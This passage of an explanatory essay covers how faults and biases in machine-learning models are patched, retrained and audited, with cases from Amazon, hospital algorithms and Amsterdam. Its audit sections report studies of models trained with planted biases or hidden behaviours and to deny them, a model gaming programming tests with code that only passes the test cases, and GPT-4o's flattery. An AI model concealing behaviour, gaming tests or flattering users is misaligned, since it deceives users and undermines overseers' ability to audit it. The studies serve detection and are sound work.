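Prompted by Cammarata's essay, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also looked for a single neuron that detected the weak particles. Some neurons carried up to 12 percent of the response, but none fired on most of the weak particles without also firing on normal ones. The directions from the autoencoders separated the two groups, so the fault was detectable but did not correspond to any one neuron. OmniLearned is a small physics model (the version in the table has 3.3 million parameters), so this result is weak evidence about language models.

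### Many edits to the same weights

The experiments so far applied one patch at a time to an otherwise unpatched model, but an owner who uses a model for years will add many. The bias-bounty procedure handles this by re-measuring every patched subgroup and repairing any damage. Weight editing has no built-in check like this.

The mathematics of a rank-one edit shows how the damage can build up. Such an edit shifts the output for every other key by s × r, where r is the correction and s measures how closely that key resembles the edited one. Later edits therefore shift the results of earlier ones. Suppose every correction has size 1 and every later key has an s of 0.05 with the first. After 100 more edits:

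- if the shifts point in random directions, they partly cancel, and the total is about 0.05 × √100 = 0.5
- if they all point the same way, the total is 0.05 × 100 = 5

The original correction has drifted by half its size in the first case and by five times its size in the second. Patches for related biases may be closer to the second case because they involve similar sentences and push the model in similar directions.

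AlphaEdit and related methods try to prevent this with what mathematicians call a null space. As Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, summarise the approach, it projects updates away from the knowledge to be preserved. The owner first collects keys whose outputs must not change. A matrix P then removes from any key the part that lies along those protected keys. In the simplest case, where all directions are equally common, the edit becomes:

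Δ = r (P k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀ P k*)

For a protected key, P k is zero, so its output stays exactly the same no matter how many edits of this kind follow.

The method moves spillover from the cases on the owner's list to the cases that are not on it. Suppose (1, 0) is protected and the owner wants to edit the key (0.6, 0.8). P reduces the edited key to (0, 0.8). The protected key now has s = 0, where an ordinary edit would have given it 0.6, but s for the unprotected key (0, 1) rises from 0.8 to 0.8/0.64 = 1.25. If the edited key were (0.99, 0.14), almost identical to the protected one, s for (0, 1) would be about 7.

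This can be a worthwhile trade-off for general knowledge, because a large sample of ordinary text provides the list. It is riskier for bias, because text about a small group may be rare in that sample, and the method will then treat the directions that text uses as free for edits. Space for edits is also limited. A layer whose keys have 4,096 entries has only 4,096 independent directions, so protecting each new edit leaves less room for the next.

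### Patches stored outside the weights

GRACE, a method designed for long series of edits, avoids the problem by leaving the model's weights unchanged. It stores a key and a correction for each patch. When the activations for a new input are close enough to a stored key, the model uses that key's correction. Patches therefore cannot gradually degrade the original model, and an owner can delete one without affecting the rest.

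It is hard to decide how close an input must be to a stored patch for the patch to apply. For example, a patch at (1, 0) with a radius of 0.5 covers an input at (0.9, 0.3), about 0.32 away, but not one at (0.6, 0.8), about 0.89 away. A wider radius covers more cases of the same fault, but also more inputs the model already handled correctly. External storage is therefore better at preventing accumulated damage than at making corrections generalize.

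Malomgré and Simoens use a similar design for a different type of model, one that scores a simulated robot's behaviour during training. Such a model may give a high score to a robot that holds an odd pose instead of walking. Each patch lowers the score for behaviour that resembles the fault:

reduction = η × exp(−d² / (2σ²))

Here d is the distance from the centre of the patch, σ is the patch's width and η is its strength. With η = 0.5 and σ = 1, a patch lowers the score by only 0.07 at a distance of 2. Ten patches at that distance together lower it by 0.68. Local patches can therefore add up if they cluster, which is likely when people keep finding faults of the same type.

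Malomgré and Simoens's system tests each patch on examples of good behaviour before accepting it, and rejects or narrows any patch that lowers scores on those examples. Owners of other models could do the same with cases they want to protect. The test cannot protect good behaviour that is missing from the examples. Checking every patch for every input gets slower as patches accumulate, so the system looks up only the patches near that input. Malomgré and Simoens add that where a fixed rule that takes little compute can identify the unwanted behaviour, it may be simpler to apply the rule directly. The physics filter is an example.

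### Whether patches survive further training

Changes made to a model for other reasons can also undo patches. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment on Llama 2, fine-tuning reduced the share of edits that worked from 93 to 50 percent. If every round of fine-tuning destroyed the same proportion, 27 percent would still work after two rounds and 14 percent after three. The losses would probably slow down, since the edits that survive one round are likely to be sturdier.

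The physics model gave a more hopeful result. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained a new component on top of each repaired network to predict the mass of a jet, a task not used in the repairs. With the original network, adding one weak photon moved the prediction by 10.6 billion electronvolts. With the networks repaired by the agents' edits or by removing the three directions, it moved by only 1.1 billion. With the network repaired by fine-tuning, it still moved by 5.0 billion, so fine-tuning had corrected the known symptom better than its cause. But this test was easier than ordinary fine-tuning, because the repaired weights stayed fixed while the new component trained.

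LEACE did less well in Belrose and colleagues' test on biographies, where retraining the classifier undid about two-thirds of the improvement. This is possibly because gender helped to predict people's professions, so training rewarded the classifier for using any remaining traces of gender, whereas probably nothing in the jet data rewarded attention to weak photons. If this is right, a correction is least durable when the unwanted feature makes predictions more accurate. Asthma made predictions more accurate in the pneumonia records, so further training on them would push a patched network back toward its original fault.

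Some corrections may also leave the original content in place. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models from which developers had tried to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The study did not cover bias or test later fine-tuning, but further training could presumably restore a hidden fault more easily than a removed one.

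An owner can limit these losses by keeping the test cases for every patch, rerunning them after each round of training, and reapplying any patch that has failed. This only works if whoever maintains the patches knows that the model has changed, and a hospital that rents a model from a vendor may not know.

### Corrections that depend on earlier corrections

A patch can also fail when someone improves the model underneath it. Sculley and co-authors at Google described "correction cascades" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). A team has a model for one problem and needs to solve a slightly different problem, so it trains a second model to correct the first model's output. Another team then corrects the second model, and so on. Each layer depends on the errors of the layers below.

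Suppose a vendor's model gives asthmatics a 5 percent risk of dying when the right figure is 15. The hospital adds ten points to their scores. Later it finds this is too much for asthmatics under 30 and subtracts four points from their scores. Then the vendor fixes the original fault, so the model gives every asthmatic the correct risk for their age. The hospital's corrections still apply, so older asthmatics now score ten points too high and younger ones six points too high, and the hospital makes worse decisions than it did before the vendor's fix.

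Sculley and co-authors called the result an improvement deadlock, because improving any one part can make the whole system less accurate. The hospital might reasonably refuse the update and keep a model it knows is faulty. MCGrad's corrections have the same weakness, because its decision trees use the original model's score as an input.

Patches inside a model are even more closely tied to one version of it. A stored key in GRACE, or a concept direction for gender, is defined in terms of a particular network's activations. If the vendor trains a new network, the same key or direction no longer has the same meaning, and the owner has to compute these patches again. Instructions and output rules remain readable, so the owner can check which ones the new version still needs.

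Sculley and co-authors recommended either adding inputs that let the original model learn the correction itself or accepting the expense of building a separate model for the new problem. Both require training, and a hospital that only rents the model needs the vendor's help for the first.

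## Faults that nobody has found yet

Rerunning old test cases after an update shows whether a known fault has come back, but it doesn't reveal faults that nobody has thought to test for. Amazon had this problem with an experimental recruiting tool.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that an Amazon team began work in 2014 on programs that gave job applicants one to five stars. The team built 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained them on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. Each model learned to recognise about 50,000 terms. By 2015 the company had realised that the system treated male and female applicants for technical jobs differently. It marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club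 captain".

Engineers made the programs neutral to these terms, but people familiar with the project told Dastin that this did not rule out other ways of discriminating. The models also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", and neutralising "women's" would not have changed that.

Amazon's recruiting tool is weaker evidence against patching than it may seem, because bias was not its only problem. Its models also often recommended unqualified people, and the results were almost random. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

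Amazon could have tested for other causes of the same bias without knowing what they were. With a fair measure of qualification, it could have compared average ratings to see whether men got more stars than equally qualified women, whichever words caused the gap. But this test covers only the groups that somebody chooses to compare. A gap that affected only women over 50 could fail to show up in the average for all women.

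### What a clean test result means

Suppose a model makes no serious mistakes on n independent test cases. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. Setting that probability to 5 percent gives a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

*Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that such a result does not prove a treatment safe, and that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. More test cases of asthmatics in intensive care would not have revealed the danger in the pneumonia network.

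If a model handles 10,000 test cases without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate for the whole population is 0.03 percent. A subgroup that makes up 1 percent of those cases has only 100 of them, so its bound is 3 percent. The model could fail 30 out of every 1,000 people in that subgroup and still have about a 5 percent chance of handling all 100 cases correctly.

Bias in hiring usually appears as a difference in selection rates, which takes more data to detect. Suppose a model selects 50 percent of one group and 45 percent of another. A tester wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this gap, and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none. The test then needs:

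people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

If the comparison group is very large, about 780 members of the smaller group are enough. If the smaller group makes up 1 percent of applicants, finding that many still takes about 78,000 applications. The table shows what 10,000 cases can establish about groups of different sizes. The last column is for a model that selects half of everyone else.

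| Group's share of cases | Members | Upper bound on failure rate after no failures | Gap in selection rates that the test has an 80% chance of detecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.3% | about 5 points |
| 1% | 100 | 3% | about 14 points |
| 0.1% | 10 | 26% | more than 40 points |

### Combinations of features

Ten yes-or-no features, such as being over 65 or having asthma, define 2^10 = 1,024 full combinations. If 10,000 cases were spread evenly, each combination would have about ten members, as in the last row of the table. Real cases are spread unevenly, so many combinations would have none. A subgroup can also leave some features unspecified, as "women over 65 with asthma" does, which brings the number of possible groups to 3^10 = 59,049, including the whole population.

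Testing only pairs of features is more manageable, since ten features give 180 such groups. But if two unrelated features each apply to 10 percent of people, only 1 percent have both.

When many groups are tested, some will also pass by luck. If 1,024 groups each had 100 test cases and a true failure rate of 3 percent, about 49 of them would show no failures. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* describes a formula for the upper bound on the failure rate that works for confidence levels other than 95 percent. An owner who wants to be 95 percent confident about all 1,024 groups at once needs a much higher confidence level for each, which raises the bound for a group with no failures in 100 tests from 3 to about 9.5 percent.

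None of this makes hidden faults likely. Most combinations will have no special fault, and the cause of a fault often affects a larger group that is easier to test. But test data alone cannot rule out serious faults in small groups. An owner who believes there are none needs some other reason to think the model treats those people like everyone else.

Paired tests avoid part of the problem, because testers can write cases for rare groups instead of waiting for them. Suppose a hiring model accepts only the man's version of an application in 6 percent of pairs and only the woman's version in 1 percent. This is also a gap of five points, but about 220 pairs are enough to detect it with the same power, because the two versions are otherwise identical. The choice of features then limits the search. Amazon's models recognised 50,000 terms, which form about 1.25 billion pairs of terms, so testers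 have to decide which are worth testing.

### Searching for planted biases

Researchers can measure how well such searches work by planting a fault in a model and asking an auditor to find it. In *How to Train Your Model Organism* (October 2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace did this with demographic biases in medicine. They trained copies of the language model Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions to have one of three biases:

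- choosing rheumatoid arthritis as the diagnosis when the patient was a woman
- choosing the most aggressive treatment when the patient was 19, 23 or 28
- choosing the weakest medication or dose when the patient was Asian

For each bias, the researchers rewarded the biased answer on 1,500 training questions and the original answer on another 500 about patients outside the affected group, so that the model would learn to treat the groups differently instead of always giving the same kind of answer. They trained only the model's choice of answer, not its reasoning. They then audited the 163 models that had learned their bias reliably.

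The auditor was another language model, which was told only that the medical model might be biased. It first received ten of the medical model's answers, including three that showed the bias. It could then write its own cases and question the medical model for up to 15 turns. A third model scored the auditor's final description of the bias from 1 to 5.

The auditor did best on race and worst on age, although it questioned the age-biased models most. Its results probably differed because the models revealed some biases more often than others. Their written reasoning openly relied on race in 79 percent of biased answers, on gender in 44 percent and on age in only 9 percent. Models that revealed their bias more often were much easier to audit, with a rank correlation of 0.79. The success on race is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because the hiring models that favoured applicants by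 race never mentioned race in their reasoning. All 163 models had a planted bias, so the scores do not measure how often the auditor would have flagged an unbiased model as biased.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* describes a search for biases that does not rely on the model to report them. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes features that might affect the decision. The program then tests each feature on many pairs of applications. To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour each of 20 features, one at a time. The search found 34 of the 40 biases and got the direction right each time. It missed the other six because it ignores features that a model openly gives as reasons, and it wrongly counted ordinary financial language as such a reason.

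That is a high success rate, though a bias that comes from an instruction may be simpler than one learned from data. The search also found biases that nobody had planted. The model QwQ-32B accepted Spanish-speaking applicants 4 percentage points more often for a software job whose description did not mention languages. Two Gemma models approved loans more often when the application was written formally. But the search covers only features that the language model or a person proposes, and it tests them one at a time, so it could miss a bias that appears only when two features combine.

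Rules that combined several facts were much harder to find than rules that used one in Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues' *Pando* (2026). They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of ten listed facts. An auditing program saw ten random decisions from a model and had to predict others. When the models gave no explanations, the program was right 94 percent of the time for rules with one fact, but only 57 percent for rules with four. Guessing would get about half right. A four-fact rule had 16 possible paths to a decision, so ten examples left at least six of them unseen. More examples improved the predictions, and a real auditor could do better still by choosing its questions.

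### When access to internals helps

Access to a model's activations did not consistently help these auditors. Wang and colleagues tried three tools. Sparse autoencoders list concepts that are active inside the model. The Jacobian lens lists words that the middle-layer activations are pushing the model towards. Honesty steering is supposed to make the model more truthful by adding a direction to its activations. All three improved the audits of race-biased models, but steering lowered the average audit score for age-biased models by 0.21 points.

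Two of their examples show how this happened. One race-biased model chose the lowest dose for a 35-year-old Asian man. The Jacobian lens listed "Asians" and "ethnicity" with "minimal" and "smaller", and the auditor concluded that the model was underdosing Asian patients. Without the lens, the auditor had reported only that the model generally tended to give unsound answers. In another example, steering made an age-biased model falsely state that a patient was taking lithium. The auditor suspected a bias involving lithium and bipolar disorder and never tested age. The auditor's score fell from 3.11 to 1, the lowest possible.

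In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with 14 other planted behaviours, none of them a demographic bias. Examples include flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They also trained their 56 models not to admit the behaviour. An auditing agent made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat and 22.3 percent with honesty steering added. Its best result, 58 percent, came from a tool that used another model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue. This tool did not require access to the audited model's internals.

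Sheshadri and colleagues found that auditing agents often failed to use good evidence. In one case, the model cheated on programming tests by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder pointed to concepts about competitive programming, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Better agents might make more use of such evidence, so the low success rates reflect the limits of the auditor (Claude Haiku 4.5) as well as those of the tools.

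In the experiment by Zhong and colleagues, the only internal tools that helped were those that measured how strongly each fact influenced the decision. They improved predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. The best of them helped more with identifying which facts mattered, raising the score for this by about 17 points out of 100 when the models gave no explanations. That result may matter more for bias, because an owner who learns that a model uses race has found a fault even without knowing the exact rule.

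Examining a model's internals can also reveal a fault that nobody planted. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for concepts in two Gemma 2 models that predicted a patient's race from hospital notes, only 4.3 percent of which mentioned race. The strongest predictor was active on words such as "African American", but also on mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. When they artificially strengthened this concept, the share of patients that the models judged likely to become belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other. Strengthening a concept associated with white patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points.

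This experiment shows that the association can affect decisions, but the researchers pushed the activations to artificial levels, so merely stating a patient's race might change the answer less. Ahsan and Wallace also started by looking for race, so the method depended on someone choosing what to look for. Labels can also mislead. A public database described one concept as "vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in the hospital notes it was active on text about replacing heart valves.

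### Planted faults and natural ones

Tools that find planted faults may not find faults that arise by accident. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits in models, such as mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, but the success of tools that read the models' internals still varied greatly with the training method. The habit was often harder to find when the researchers had mixed the examples that taught it into an original stage of training, which is closer to how a natural bias arises.

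This suggests that many audits with planted faults were too easy, but the evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of these models and found that one tool worked better on those that had kept more of their general ability. In their own medical models, the Jacobian lens revealed more in models with race bias if they had kept more medical knowledge, but less in models with gender bias if they had kept more of their ability to chat. It is therefore unclear how far, or even in which direction, the published success rates are wrong for natural faults.

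A patch may make the remaining faults harder to find. In the study by Sheshadri and colleagues, average success across tools was 51.3 percent for the easiest type of model and 22.2 percent for the hardest, partly because the hardest had been trained more strongly not to admit the behaviour. An ordinary patch isn't meant to hide anything, but it can also remove a visible symptom. When Amazon neutralised the term "women's", it removed the clearest clue for anyone looking for bias in its models.

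### Reading the model or testing it

Reading a model has an advantage over testing it when nobody knows what to test. The pneumonia team found a rule about asthma without looking for one. Anyone who reads a short model sees all its terms, including those for rare groups, without needing 1,560 patients with each condition, so they largely avoid having to choose what to test.

Testing works better than reading the model when many small effects add up. Suppose a readable hiring model adds 0.01 stars for each of several hundred verbs, and men's résumés contain on average 30 more of these verbs than women's, which gives men an extra 0.3 stars. A reader could check every term, including "executed" and "captured", without objecting to any, but comparing men's and women's scores would show the gap. Readers can also miss the same fault because they share an assumption. Someone who considers formal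 writing a sign of reliability might approve a term that rewards it, and notice the effect on less educated applicants only in the results.

The two methods therefore find different faults, and the owner of a readable model can use both. The owner of an opaque model can test it but has only partial ways of reading it. These methods can find serious faults, as the search that found the preference for Spanish speakers shows, but no audit described here comes close to showing that few faults remain.

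### Evidence that audits find most serious faults

A convincing trial would plant biases through ordinary training data, including some that affect only rare combinations of features. The auditors would not know what kind of bias to expect, and some models would have no planted bias, so that false accusations would count against the auditors. By the rule of three, if they found all 30 independently planted faults, the 95 percent upper bound on the share they miss would be about 10 percent. That bound would apply only to faults like those planted.

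Natural faults need a different check, because nobody knows how many there are. Owners could record the faults found after an audited model goes into use, and see which ones the audit missed. They could also give the same model to two independent teams. Suppose the first team finds 20 faults and the second finds 15, of which 10 are the same. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so if it also finds about half of all faults, there are about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. But this assumes that all faults are equally easy to find. If some are so obscure that both teams are likely to miss them, the true number is higher.

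## Retraining and readable models as alternatives

Besides patching known faults, an owner who suspects others that no audit has found can retrain the model or replace it with a readable one. Retraining can change everything a model learned from its data, and a readable model lets people check each term for faults. Each approach has worked well in some cases, and the city of Amsterdam tried both at once.

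### Changing what a model predicts

The most successful retraining in this literature concerns the health algorithm that underestimated the needs of Black patients. Mullainathan examined it with Ziad Obermeyer and two others in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in their course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Hospitals used the algorithm to choose patients for a programme that offered extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. The hospital in the study automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

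The algorithm did not receive race as an input. It predicted patients' medical costs for the next year about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably in part because of barriers to getting care. Predicted costs therefore understated how sick Black patients were relative to white patients.

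A patch judged against the old target, cost, would have corrected almost nothing. Multicalibration compares predictions with recorded outcomes, and predicted costs already matched recorded costs. A bias bounty would have rejected any submission that raised the scores of sick Black patients with low costs, because the new scores would have predicted their costs less accurately. The owner could have added points to every Black patient's score, but would have needed a measure of illness to know how many. Even then, the ranking within each group would still have favoured people who used a lot of care over sicker people who used little.

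Obermeyer and colleagues instead trained three new models on the same inputs, changing only the outcome each model predicted. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model scored highest.

| Outcome predicted | Black patients in this group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
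| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The third model is the best of the three on the measure that matters for the programme, although it is the worst on the old measure, the share of costs accounted for by the patients it selects.

The manufacturer then checked the finding on 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. A new version that predicted a combination of health and costs reduced this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

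The new target is also imperfect, because a chronic condition appears in the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it. A model that predicts recorded conditions may therefore still underestimate illness in people who rarely see a doctor, but recorded conditions are much closer to need than cost is. The retraining worked because hospitals already had this better measure. The pneumonia team had nothing similar, because there was no record of how asthmatics would have done at home.

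### Retraining only the last layer

Retraining a large neural network can be expensive, so some researchers retrain only its last layer. The earlier layers turn an input into a list of features, and the last layer uses a weighted sum of those features to reach a decision. If the network has learned the right features but gives too much weight to a misleading one, changing the last layer's weights may be enough to correct it.

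Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that networks that rely on misleading features have often learned the relevant ones too. One of their tests used pictures of birds on artificial backgrounds. Waterbirds usually appeared over water and landbirds over land, and only 56 of 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird over land. A network trained on these pictures did badly on birds against the unusual background, with 74 percent accuracy for the worst combination. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, its accuracy for the worse type of bird was 94 percent, which showed that it could recognise the birds but relied too heavily on the background.

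Their method has three steps:

1. Train the network on all the data in the usual way.
2. Collect a small set in which every combination of label and misleading cue is equally common.
3. Discard the last layer and fit a new one on that set, leaving the other layers as they are.

In a simplified version, a network scores each picture as 1 × bird + 2 × background, where each feature is +1 for water and −1 for land. A waterbird over land scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the network classifies it as a landbird. In the balanced set, the background does not predict the type of bird, so a new last layer trained on that set gives the background a weight near 0. The same picture then scores about +1, and the network correctly classifies it as a waterbird.

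| Task | Misleading cue | Accuracy for the worst group | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a social group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |
| Whether one sentence contradicts another | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |

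Average accuracy fell because the misleading cue gave the right answer for most people in the data. In the hair task, for example, blond men made up only 1 percent of the pictures, so a network that used maleness as evidence against blond hair was usually right.

Later studies reported gains even when the data used to retrain the last layer were as unbalanced as the original data, which would have spared owners from labelling groups. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested this by varying the size of the minority groups in both stages of training. Retraining the last layer helped substantially only when its data were better balanced than the original data. A network trained from the start on equally balanced data did about as well. The method's main practical advantage is therefore that the owner has to balance only a small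 set.

Some versions need no group labels and instead give more weight to cases that the original network got wrong. One makes the weight proportional to exp(−γp), where p is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. With γ = 4, a case with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. Since minority groups contain more of the errors, this partly balances the groups. But Hill and colleagues conclude that exact group labels still give the best results. As *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) points out, methods that use such labels assume that the owner knows which groups matter. They can therefore correct faults the owner suspects but do little about others.

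The method also fails when relevant and misleading information share the same features, because the last layer can only turn such a feature up or down as a whole. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured how often this happens with images that joined a photograph, which determined the right answer, to a handwritten digit that usually agreed with it. They replaced each half in turn and recorded how far the output moved:

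reliance on the photograph = (change from replacing the photograph) / (sum of the changes from replacing each half)

Retraining the last layer raised the network's score from 69.9 to 81.6 percent. A network trained on data in which the digits were uninformative scored 95.6 percent, so the digit still had considerable influence on the retrained network. Chew and Wang traced the problem to a step that averages each feature over the whole image, which mixes information from the two halves. Replacing it with a step that learns which parts of the image to use raised the score to 95.2 percent. This fix relies on the two cues being in different parts of the image. Hospital records have no such layout, so the result gives little reason to expect the same success with asthma.

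Retraining the last layer of the pneumonia network on balanced data would have had the same weakness as removing asthma from the inputs. At best, the network would have learned that asthma makes no difference to the risk.

### Going back to an earlier version

If a recent update introduced a fault, the owner can restore the previous version. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, excessively agreeable. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI chose between giving the model an instruction and using a different model, although the fault was not a bias between groups.

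OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reversed the update. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a user's message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change was quick and was meant to prevent much of the harm in the meantime, but OpenAI gave no figures for how well it worked. Speed mattered because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

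The fault came from retraining. OpenAI had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Results from its standard tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but no test before release specifically measured flattery. Retraining, like patching, can therefore have side effects, and testing each change separately may not reveal them.

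Restoring an old version works only if that version lacks the fault. Amazon could not have fixed its recruiting tool this way, because the bias came from the résumés the models had been trained on from the start.

### Editing a readable model

Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data in 2015 with a readable model that was much more flexible than logistic regression. It adds up separate terms, each of which depends on one or two facts about the patient:

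log-odds of death = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Training determines the shape of each function f, which a doctor can view as a graph. The term for age, for example, is flat at about −0.25 up to age 50, then climbs to about +0.35 by age 85. The model had 56 terms, 46 depending on a single fact and ten on a pair of facts.

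The asthma term was negative, as it had been in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues describe two ways to correct it: deleting the term or redrawing its graph so that asthma raises the risk. Suppose asthma contributes −0.5 to a patient's total of −2.2, which corresponds to a 10 percent risk of death. Deleting the term raises the total to −1.7, or 15 percent. Redrawing it as +0.5 raises the total to −1.2, or 23 percent. The other graphs stay the same, so the owner knows what the patch changed without testing for unintended effects elsewhere.

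In the same graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected that this was because, as with asthma, these patients received earlier and more aggressive care. They would have removed or edited both terms if further investigation had confirmed it. Researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed either pattern. The graph for heart rate had a strange shape because the data contained no rates between 40 and 120. Someone had apparently coded every rate in that range as zero, meaning normal.

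Doctors who edit the model by hand still have to choose a value for the new asthma term, because the data cannot show how high it should be. Some of the false pattern may also remain in the terms for related features, such as wheezing. Caruana and colleagues warn that the graphs of correlated features depend on which other features are in the model. A doctor who deletes the asthma term would have to check the terms for wheezing and lung disease as well.

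Choosing the readable model did not measurably reduce accuracy on these data. The comparison below gives the area under the curve for predicting which patients would die of pneumonia and which would return to hospital within 30 days. Random forests and boosted trees combine many decision trees and are opaque.

| Model | Pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
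| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |

The old neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, so the additive model roughly matched it. The test set had 4,352 patients, of whom perhaps 470 died, so each figure in the pneumonia column has a standard error of about 0.01. Comparing models on the same patients is more precise, but the differences are small enough that the ranking could still change with another sample. The results support saying that the readable model was about as good as the others, but they don't show that it was better.

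These figures date from 2015 and come from two hospital datasets, so they are not enough to establish how readable models compare with the best current methods. They are consistent with Caruana's later view that readable models lose little accuracy on tabular data, and with Rudin's similar claim. They do not apply to images or free text.

The second task also shows how readability declines with size. That model used 3,956 features and had more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues examined three patients and listed the six terms that contributed most to each one's risk, rather than trying to present the whole model. This is useful to a doctor discharging a patient, but a bad term that affects only a few patients could go unread for years.

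### Amsterdam's readable welfare model

Amsterdam's welfare department wanted a model that would be both readable and fair. The city began designing it in 2019, the year a scandal broke over a national algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud. The authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The new model, Smart Check, would select welfare applications for investigation, which caseworkers had done until then. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. They found no wrongdoing in more than half of cases.

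Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the precautions Amsterdam took with Smart Check. The model was an explainable boosting machine, a type of additive model like the one for pneumonia. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. It also consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients and advocates. The council persuaded the city to drop some features but wanted the project stopped.

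The training data were less satisfactory. They came from 3,400 past investigations, so the model learned only about people whom caseworkers had already suspected. More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people. The city admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgement. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* adds that if caseworkers had wrongly labelled more foreigners than Dutch people, the model would have learned to do the same.

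In 2022 the city ran the model on recent applications and had experts check the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality, 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people who were not Dutch, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often.

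The city corrected this by retraining the model with new weights for the examples, not by editing terms. Investigation-worthy cases counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if they had a Western one, and the weights for the other cases went the opposite way. In a common version of this method, the weights make the label equally frequent in each group. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants have the label. Weights of 50/60 for those 60 and 50/40 for those 40, with matching weights for everyone else, give the label half the total weight in each group. Inferring nationality from the 15 features then doesn't help the model predict the label.

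In tests, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and chose cases better than staff did.

### Why equalising one error widened another

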